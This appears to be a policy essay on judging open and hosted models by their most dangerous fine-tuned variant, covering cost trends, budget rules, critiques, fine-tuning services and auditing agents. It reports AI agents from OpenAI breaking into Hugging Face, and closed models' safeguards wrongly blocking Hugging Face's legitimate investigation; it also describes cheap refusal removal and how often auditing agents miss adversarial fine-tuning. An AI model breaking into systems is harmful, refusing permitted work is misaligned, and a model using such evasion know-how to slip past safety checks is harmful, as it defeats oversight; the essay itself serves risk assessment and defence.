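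The compute spent on fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much the model changes. Suppose a model took 3×10^25 operations to train, and someone fine-tunes it with 1% as many and gets a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on some task. On that task, the model now performs like one trained with 1.5×10^26 operations, which is above the 10^26 at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. Yet the fine-tuning used only 3% of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute.

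However, the measure can exaggerate gains when larger models hardly do better on a test, because even a small improvement then counts as an enormous amount of compute. Davidson and colleagues calculated a CEG of 1,700 for fine-tuning on one maths test and only 5 on another, and they found some of these estimates implausible. They also relied on results from other researchers, who may have chosen tests that made their methods look better.

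Fine-tuning often improves one narrow skill, while more pre-training improves many, so a CEG of 5 on one task doesn't mean the model has improved in general as much as it would with five times the pre-training compute. This difference matters less for a risk assessment, since an attacker may need only one skill. But Davidson and colleagues mostly measured gains on ordinary tests of maths, coding and factual knowledge, so an assessor can't simply apply their CEG figures to weapons work.

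### How a budget ages

The cost of a modification falls as people find ways to get the same result from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a modification that costs B₀ today will cost, after t years,

B₀ / r^t.

Estimates of r for AI training vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 6. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, and attributed the remaining improvement to better algorithms and data. The estimate ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family is used. A second measure, based on the most efficient models, gives about 9.

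*The Price of Progress* (2025) supports a lower figure of about 3, although it studied the cost of running models rather than training them. It compared prices for open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. At the high end, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute.

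The table applies these rates to a modification that costs $1 million today.

| Efficiency gain per year | Source of the rate | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | *The Price of Progress* | $333,000 | $111,000 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, main estimate | $167,000 | $28,000 |
| 9 times | Ho and colleagues, second measure | $111,000 | $12,000 |
| 60 times | MIRI | $17,000 | $280 |

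Applying any of these rates to fine-tuning is an assumption. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post, warns that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training. It also describes evidence that efficiency gains grow with training compute, in which case small runs may benefit less. The post's best guess, which does include post-training, is that efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over two years, that range would cut the cost of the $1 million modification to between $250,000 and $400.

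The post also attributes much of the progress to better training data. Better maths data may do little for an attacker who needs data about pathogens, so the cost of training a model in dangerous skills could fall more slowly than the cost of training it in ordinary ones.

Only the computing part of the budget shrinks in this calculation. If $400,000 of the $1 million pays for experts and data, a sixfold yearly gain reduces the total to about $417,000 after two years, compared with $28,000 if the whole budget pays for computing. Experts and data can be the larger part of a small attack's budget, as they were when researchers removed GPT-4's refusals in 2023. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting the data is a serious obstacle, and note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The calculation also leaves out falling chip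 prices, which would lower the cost further.

Test results become outdated as efficiency improves, which is hardest to deal with for open weights because they stay available indefinitely. To cover an attacker who will have $1 million to spend on computing two years after release, an evaluator would need to spend $9 million today if efficiency triples each year, or $36 million if it improves sixfold each year. A hosted provider can avoid this larger initial expense by repeating its $1 million test every year.

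### Three rules for using a budget

An assessor could fix one budget for every test, report how much it costs to fine-tune a model to the danger threshold, or weight different budgets by how many attackers have them. In an invented example, model P reaches the threshold after $5,000 of fine-tuning and model Q after $500,000. Among the people who would misuse either model, 1,000 have $100 each, 50 have $10,000 each and two have $1 million each. Tests with a fixed budget of $10,000 would flag only P, and tests with $1 million would flag both. Counting attackers by budget, 52 could afford to bring P to the threshold and two could afford to bring Q there.

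| Rule | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the budget at $1,000 | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| Fix the budget at $1 million | Above threshold | Above threshold |
| Report the cost of reaching the threshold | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Count the attackers who can afford it | 52 | 2 |

A fixed budget gives a clear answer, and outsiders can compare developers that all use the same one. A regulator can also set it before anyone knows the results, which stops a company from choosing a convenient figure afterwards. But neither fixed budget in the table distinguishes P from Q, though one costs a hundred times as much to make dangerous as the other. The regulator would also have to revise the figure as fine-tuning gets cheaper.

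Reporting the cost, written E*(M, T) in tamper-resistance notation, does distinguish them. Readers can compare the figure with their own view of who the attackers are and adjust it as costs fall. But experiments only give bounds on this cost, and somebody still has to decide whether $5,000 is too cheap.

Weighting each budget by the number of attackers who have it comes closest to measuring the risk, since a modification that 52 people can afford is normally more worrying than one that only two can. But nobody has a reliable count of would-be attackers at each budget. The weights also have to reflect how much harm each attacker could do, since two attackers with $1 million may be more dangerous than 50 with $10,000.

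For open weights, a simple count also ignores sharing. If one of the two rich attackers publishes a tuned version of Q, all 1,052 people can download it. What matters then is the chance that anyone publishes. If n groups can make the modification and each independently has a chance q of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 10%, this is 19% for Q, which two groups can afford to modify, and more than 99% for P, which 52 can. Q is still the safer model to release, but by much less than you would expect from the cost of modifying it if one of those two groups is determined to share its modified version.

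For open weights, combining the first two rules is probably most workable. Developers would agree on a maximum budget, large enough for a capable group that might publish its work, and report the cheapest way they found to reach the threshold within that budget. Weighting is more practical on a hosted service, because the provider knows how many customers can buy each amount of training, though it can only guess how many of them mean harm.

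## The case against judging a model by its worst variant

Choosing a budget gives C*(M, B) a definite value, but a company still needs a reason to base its release decision on that value. Some critics reject judging a model by its worst variant, whatever the budget. They argue that safety depends on use, that only added risk matters, that whoever retrains a model is responsible for it, or that the rule would keep useful models from people who need them. Other critics object mainly to the attacker the assessor assumes, and a better choice of budget can answer much of their criticism.

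### Safety depends on how people use a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the harm comes from the linked web page or the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails as well.

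They make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary laboratory work, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cultures without infecting oneself, and spreading the result. They conclude that defences should mostly sit outside the model, in places like email scanners, and on this view testing the worst variant is the wrong way to look for safety.

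This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, but a worst-variant test doesn't rely on them. It measures skill, such as whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and skill depends on the model and its tools much more than safety does. Narayanan and Kapoor also want red teams to find out what attackers can do with the best models, so that defenders get an early warning. To do that, red teams would have to fine-tune any model that attackers can fine-tune.

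*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it. Filtering the training data, for example, can only happen before the model exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor are still right that a score doesn't measure risk by itself. Whether 60 points on a biology test is too many depends partly on whether companies that make DNA to order check what their customers are buying. Tse and colleagues accept this. In their framework, the same capability can be above or below the danger threshold, depending on how much harm a society can withstand when the model is released. An assessor can't find the threshold T by studying the model alone, and has to revise it as outside defences improve or weaken.

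### Only added risk should count

A model that can explain how a pathogen spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore want assessors to measure marginal risk, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They propose six steps:

1. Name the threat, the attackers and their resources.
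2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. In one, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They were judging the models of early 2024, long before an open-weight model like GLM-5.3 could write complete browser exploits.

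Kapoor and colleagues' other case was sexual images of real people made without consent, where they found considerable marginal risk. People could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once somebody shared the tuned model, non-experts could use it too. Modified models therefore accounted for much of the marginal risk in the case where they found more of it.

This suggests that marginal risk and worst-variant testing are compatible. Let C₀(B) be the highest score anyone can reach with budget B if the new model M is never released. What M adds for an attacker with that budget is

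C*(M, B) − C₀(B).

The table gives invented figures for a new open-weight model, with the danger threshold at 60.

| Attacker's budget | Best score without M | Best score with M | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 35 | 38 | 3 |
| $1,000 | 38 | 62 | 24 |
| $1 million | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| $1 billion | 90 | 90 | 0 |

An assessor who compares only released models will report that the model adds 3 points. For an attacker with $1,000, it adds 24 points, which takes the attacker from below the threshold to above it.

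Deciding what to compare a release with is harder. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two options. A pre-AI baseline is fixed, for instance at the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so each release can raise the baseline for the next. Developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

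Suppose the best available score is 40, and a company may release any model that adds no more than 5 points to the best score so far. Five releases in a row score 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60. Each passes because it adds only 4 points, but the fifth is 20 points above the original 40 and reaches the danger threshold.

Wallace and colleagues warned about this when they tested gpt-oss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to justify open-weight releases by comparing them with earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in total risk harder to notice.

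Competition makes the problem worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* reports that some companies' frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. A company that does this may have misjudged the competitor's model. Some harms, such as bad health advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second model with weak safeguards adds to them. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, but warns that each company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

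A fixed limit achieves little once someone else has broken it, because blocking another model then protects few people and denies users its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, worries that fixed standards could handicap a company whose competitors are less careful, though it concedes that marginal comparisons allow "risk creep".

The sensible compromise is to start with a fixed limit on risk and allow an exception when a model adds little risk beyond what already exists. A company that claims the exception should publish the baseline it used and compare its model, after fine-tuning, with other fine-tuned models.

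### Whoever retrains the model is responsible

Chief Judge Cooke held that a manufacturer wasn't liable for a customer's alteration to a moulding machine, however foreseeable the alteration was. Applied to AI, the argument is that a developer who releases a model that refuses dangerous requests has done its part. If someone else pays $50 to remove the refusals and then uses the model to hurt people, that person made both choices, and it seems unfair to hold them against the developer.

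The argument for blaming the attacker rather than the developer has some force, but a risk assessment is a prediction of what will happen if the developer releases the model, and that doesn't depend on who deserves the blame. A developer can believe that the attacker would be wholly responsible for an attack and still decide not to make it possible. The developer is also the only party certain to be around before release, whereas the person who later retrains the model may be anonymous or unable to pay for the damage.

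Developers can also easily foresee this kind of modification. Models that have had their refusals removed are commonly called "abliterated", and a search for that word on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 results, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

Even people sympathetic to open models don't put all the responsibility on whoever modifies them. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the burden of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones. They also refer to the principle that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. When someone can remove a model's refusals for $50, that is probably the original developer.

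So the objection justifies duties for whoever makes a very large modification, as in SB 1047 and the EU guidelines, but the developer still has to consider cheap ones. Kapoor and colleagues describe the division of responsibility for open models as unclear, and recommend that developers say which safety practices they have carried out and which they are leaving to others. For fine-tuning, a developer could state the largest budget it has tested, so that anyone planning a larger modification knows that testing it is up to them.

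### The rule would keep useful models from defenders and customers

According to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*, there had been reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies responded on July 24, 2026, by defending open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

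More than 70 companies signed within days, and the total passed 270 by August 3, though Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend, although they mostly sell closed models.

The signatories argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can adapt an open-weight model without paying to train one or depending on a single supplier. They also argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to detect and simulate attacks. They add that many outside researchers can look for flaws in a model they can inspect. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they don't think a ban is the right response.

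Hugging Face, which signed the letter, had just run into this problem. When it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, CBS News reports. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate instead. A provider could give vetted defenders a closed model that doesn't refuse, but a company may not have time to apply during an emergency.

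The letter is mainly an argument against banning open weights, and a worst-variant test isn't a ban. OpenAI released gpt-oss after putting it through the most demanding published test of this kind. The signatories also call for rigorous evaluation and red teaming, which could include fine-tuning.

However, they also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which could conflict with worst-variant testing. The two are compatible if a laboratory demonstration counts as a demonstrated harm. But if someone has to be hurt first, no test before release could justify holding a model back.

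Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the letter three days later in a post for the company. He agreed that open weights widen access and increase competition in at least some uses, and said Anthropic had never called for a ban. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

He expects the opposite in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, but a defence takes years to develop and distribute. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones are riskier.

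Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models, and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open ones. Their disagreement about defenders is still factual, and the answer probably varies by field. Giving defenders a strong hacking model may do a lot of good because a software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it, but nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly.

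The critics are right that the test leaves out a model's benefits. C*(M, B) measures only what an attacker could do, so a mildly useful model and one that would transform hospital care get the same result if their worst variants are equally dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework also leaves out the benefits of release and the downsides of withholding a model. In cybersecurity, defenders often want the same skill that makes a tuned model dangerous.

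Counting the benefits could change some decisions. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the password-lock experiments, weighs both sides in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. He estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. But he thinks open models could also reduce larger dangers from future AI by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. His figure is a rough personal estimate, but it shows why a company can't decide whether to release a model from a capability score alone.

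If a model's worst-variant result is too high for open weights, the company can still offer the model through its own service. But this would exclude customers who need to keep their data on their own machines and researchers who need the weights.

### With enough money, every model is dangerous

Narayanan and Kapoor write that red teaming shouldn't be expected to show whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". They weren't discussing budgets, but their point applies there too. If the budget B is large enough, C*(M, B) passes any threshold, because an attacker could keep training even a weak model until it became a strong one. Every model would then fail the test, so the test couldn't help decide which models to release.

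The objection holds for a test that assumes an unlimited budget, but a test with a limited budget can distinguish between models. In the table above, an attacker with $1 billion reaches 90 with or without M, so that result is no reason to hold M back. The budgets that matter most are those too small to reach the threshold without M. At $1,000, M fails the test with a score of 62, while a model that reached only 45 for the same money would pass. OpenAI assumed a seven-figure budget for gpt-oss and still found that the model stayed below its High threshold.

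Critics are right that no developer can rule out a dangerous variant of its model. A safety claim must therefore state the modification budget it assumes, and ideally a date, because a given modification gets cheaper over time. C₀(B) will also rise as other models appear, so an old model may no longer add much risk even if it has become cheap to make dangerous.

### Nobody outside can retrain a closed model

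Tse and colleagues would judge a closed model as its provider runs it. If customers can't fine-tune the model, holding it back because of its worst tuned variant would leave its users worse off and protect nobody.

This argument holds for the decision to let people use the model, as long as the developer keeps the weights private. Outsiders can't pay to fine-tune the model because nobody will sell them that service. They can still spend money on better prompts and software, which an assessor has to test separately.

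If a closed model's weights were stolen, the thief could immediately fine-tune it outside the developer's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Closed models are attractive targets because they are, on average, more capable than open ones. A thief who can break into a leading AI company probably also has the money and skill to fine-tune the stolen model.

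A company can deal with this by using the two scores for different decisions. C(M), measured with the provider's safeguards running, can help it decide whether to offer the model to customers. C*(M, B), with B set to a capable thief's budget, can help it decide how well to guard the weights. OpenAI's 2023 framework separated the two decisions in a similar way.

The company may also start selling fine-tuning a year after release, or publish the weights once it has a better model. It can run the full test just before either change, since an earlier result would be out of date by then.

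### The developer is a poor stand-in for the attacker

A company may be much better than outsiders at attacking its own model. Few attackers have the training software and private data that OpenAI used on gpt-oss. If a result depends on those resources, the company may withhold a model because of a danger that only its own staff could create.

The most dangerous variant the company builds may also be less dangerous than those outsiders eventually build. The company has a few weeks, while people who download the model have years and can use methods that nobody has invented yet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a developer has little incentive to build the strongest attack it can, because if it succeeds, it has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a dangerous tool.

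These two complaints are about different attackers, so they don't cancel out. A $1 million test by experts can overstate what a lone amateur could do this year and understate what a skilled team could do in three years. The test can still be informative about both if the company reports what it achieved at each level of spending and which steps depended on data or tools that outsiders lack.

If an assessor has to risk either overstating or understating the danger, overstating it is usually safer for open weights, because the developer can't withdraw them. This argument is weaker when the model is hosted, because the provider can restrict access if a better attack appears.

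More money won't make a developer want to find a dangerous result, so the incentive problem needs a different solution. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises release decisions that companies make under internal frameworks, without outside oversight. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that third parties lead the red teaming. They caution that outside testers have interests too, and point out that until recently much of the evidence on biological risks from language models came from groups with only a few funders. A developer could reduce both problems by having more than one outside team attack the model, with a budget agreed in advance.

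## What the assessment means for offering fine-tuning

A company that hosts its own model can keep offering it even if testing shows that the worst fine-tuned variant is dangerous, because the company can limit who may train the model, how much and by what method. In 2026 OpenAI and Mistral pulled back from ordinary fine-tuning services, while Amazon and Thinking Machines sold more training on open-weight models.

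### What customers can tune in late 2026

OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning customers can train GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on example answers until the service stops taking new jobs in January. OpenAI will shut down both models eight days later, so a model trained just before the deadline will be usable for only about a week. Reinforcement fine-tuning worked only on o4-mini, which OpenAI scheduled for shutdown on October 23, 2026, so that option is apparently already gone. OpenAI gives no reason for closing the service.

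Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud, kept more fine-tuning options available. In June 2026 it offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to its customers and of GPT-5 by invitation. It had also extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for existing customers, according to the company blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026). A developer that assesses only its own fine-tuning service can therefore miss fine-tuning that a partner sells.

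Customers apparently can't fine-tune any Claude model on Amazon Bedrock now. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku (a small model from 2024), and only for one region. But according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, the model became "legacy" in that region in March, which rules out new training jobs, and shut down there in September.

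Amazon lets customers fine-tune its Nova models. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B, as available for reinforcement fine-tuning. Amazon SageMaker added 12 more open-weight models in March, including gpt-oss-120b (AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). Customers can train those models with example answers, with reinforcement learning, or with pairs of answers marked better and worse.

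Google lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, according to Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. It is less clear which versions can be tuned. A third-party summary, streamingmeme's *Google Cloud opens supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Pro*, lists Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the 2.5 series. In April a customer asked on Google's forum when any Gemini 3 model would be tunable (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*), so tuning seems to become available some months after the models are released.

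Mistral AI no longer actively supports its ordinary fine-tuning service. It now sells Forge, a platform that lets companies and governments do much more extensive training, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. Thinking Machines lets Tinker customers supply their own data, training loops and loss functions (the formulas that training tries to minimise), which gives them unusual control over the method.

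Published worst-case tests cover some of these models. Thinking Machines tested Inkling with its refusals removed. OpenAI did the same with gpt-oss-120b, but also trained it to be more capable. OpenAI's test is also useful to Amazon, which sells reinforcement fine-tuning of the same model. It is unclear whether anyone has published a comparable test of tuned Gemini, Nova or Mistral models.

### What a host can control

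The developer of an open-weight model can filter the training data or try to make the model tamper-resistant, but only before release. A host can use the controls below for as long as it runs the service.

| Control | Part of the risk it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and method of training | New skills | Better recipes need less training |
| Training data accepted | Openly harmful training | Data that looks harmless |
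| Test of the tuned model before use | Lost refusals, and new skills if the test measures them | Behaviour the test doesn't bring out |
| Filters outside the weights | Dangerous answers, whatever the training did | Dangerous work that looks ordinary |
| Withdrawal of access | Continued misuse | Help the model has already given |

Existing limits on the amount of training seem to have more to do with running the service than with safety. OpenAI allows up to 50,000 examples in a reinforcement fine-tuning file, and Google Cloud allowed 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. Both limits are far higher than the ten examples that were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

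A limit on each job also doesn't limit the total amount of fine-tuning, because OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned. Microsoft pauses reinforcement jobs when they reach $5,000, but the customer can then resume with no further cost limit. The pause protects customers from an unexpected bill but does little to stop an attacker with more money.

Restricting the training method can do more to limit misuse. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, OpenAI's service supported only single exchanges, in which the model answers a question and a grader scores the answer. A customer therefore couldn't have the model practise hacking in a terminal over many steps, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss. The restriction would matter less for biology, where an attacker could train the model on questions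 and answers.

After a supervised fine-tuning job finishes, OpenAI tests the tuned model in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm instructions and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in any category fail. These tests can catch a model that has stopped refusing. None of them measures how good the model is at biology or hacking, so a model could pass all 13 even if fine-tuning had pushed it past a capability threshold.

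### Auditing agents

Screening the training data isn't enough on its own, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini explain in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (October 2025). They had an AI agent check each tuned model. The agent could read the training file, question the model before and after tuning, write code, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' study. It could also adapt those requests to what it found in the training file, which matters because some tuned models look safe until someone prompts them in a particular way. The agent then gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10.

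The researchers used OpenAI's service to make eight harmful models, based on published attacks, and five benign ones. The benign training data included protein science, ordinary instructions and text in Kashmiri. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and audited every model 20 times with each set of tools.

With all the tools, the agent detected the harmful model in 90 of 160 audits (56.2%) and raised a false alarm in one of 100 audits of benign models (1%). Raising the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm cut detection to 6.2%, so the detection rate depends heavily on a single audit. The false-alarm rate also comes from only five benign models, while a real service has thousands of customers with much more varied data.

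A second, steadier design had ten agents audit the model separately, then another agent review their work and give the final score. This caught 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, although the agents could only read the data and question the models. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

Some false alarms were partly justified. The model tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. A host would want to know about this even if the customer meant no harm, but it would probably warn the customer rather than ban them.

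Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs a month and ten are malicious. At the study's rates, the agent would flag about 100 harmless jobs and five or six malicious ones, so roughly one flagged job in 19 would be malicious. A small team could review 106 jobs, but four or five malicious ones would still get through. An attacker would also choose whichever method the agent was worst at detecting.

Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers can still frequently evade the agent, and that it needs to improve before a provider can rely on it. They failed to distract it with misleading training data but think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. The study also doesn't measure how often the agent would notice a customer teaching a model virology or hacking, which matters for capability thresholds. Its eight attacks made models comply with harmful requests or behave badly, and none was meant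 to teach those skills.

### A decision for an invented model

A company wants to sell fine-tuning of its closed model. The danger threshold is a score of 60. The company removes the model's refusals, which doesn't raise its score, and then trains the model for the dangerous task through the same service customers would use.

| Spent on capability training | Best score |
|---|---|
| $0 | 48 |
| $500 | 50 |
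| $1,000 | 52 |
| $2,000 | 56 |
| $5,000 | 64 |

OpenAI charged $100 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, according to VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini reasoning model with reinforcement learning*. At that price, $5,000 would pay for 50 hours.

The company could refuse to offer tuning. This would remove the danger from paying customers, but not from someone who steals the weights, and it would turn away everyone who only wants a better chatbot. Refusing would be justified if the possible harm were severe and the company had no good evidence that a milder restriction would work. It would achieve little if attackers could already tune an open-weight model to 64 for the same money.

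A $1,000 cap would keep most small customers. The table seems to support it, since the model scores 52 at that amount, but the company should first confirm the score with other methods and seeds. The cap would also have to cover all the training a model has received, so that a customer couldn't get around it by running five $1,000 jobs on the same model.

The cap wouldn't stay safe indefinitely. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the $5,000 run would cost about $830 after one year, which is under the cap.

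The company could instead allow any amount of training and test every tuned model before the customer can use it. To justify this, it should secretly submit models that it has trained past the threshold, mixed in with ordinary jobs, and measure how many the test catches. A detection rate of 56% would be far too low if the test were the only protection. Testing is also expensive. If a full test costs $300 and a typical job costs $50, testing costs six times as much as the training.

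Limiting tuning to approved customers doesn't change the score of 64, but it reduces the number of people who can reach it. The company would need evidence that its checks keep out impostors and that approved customers protect their accounts. A record of payments is poor evidence because, according to the Alignment Forum post on OpenAI's service, anyone could reach the highest customer tier by spending $1,000.

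Approval has an advantage over a cap because some legitimate customers need the training that takes the model past 60. Thinking Machines points out that the winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. A $1,000 cap might have prevented that training.

If further runs confirm the table, the best choice is probably to let anyone buy up to $1,000 of training, with the usual checks for lost refusals, and let approved customers buy more. The company would run the full capability test on each model the approved customers made, which is affordable for jobs costing thousands of dollars. If the company had only the scores at $0 and $5,000, it couldn't tell where to set a safe cap, and it should wait until it had filled in the rest of the table.

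### When to assess again

OpenAI's framework treats the start of fine-tuning as a possible reason for a new assessment, but a fine-tuning service can also become more dangerous after it opens, most clearly when the company adds a new training method. If the company tested only fine-tuning on example answers and then adds reinforcement learning, customers can train the model in skills for which they have no examples. Letting the model use tools during reinforcement learning would also be a new method, even if the product kept its name, because the model could then practise whole attacks.

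The company needs new experiments only if it raises the cap above the spending it has already tested. It has measured the model at $2,000, so it could raise the cap to that level if it decides that a score of 56 leaves enough room. Raising it to $10,000 would require new training runs. If the company states the cap in dollars, cutting the price of training has the same effect as raising the cap. At half the price, $1,000 will buy the training that used to cost $2,000.

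The company has to repeat the whole series for a stronger base model, because the new model might learn faster. If the next version scores 54 before training, adding the 4 points that the old model gained from $1,000 gives 58, which would pass, but the new model might gain 10. The company can reuse its training data and graders, and the computing for one run at each budget would cost about $8,500 at the service's own prices.
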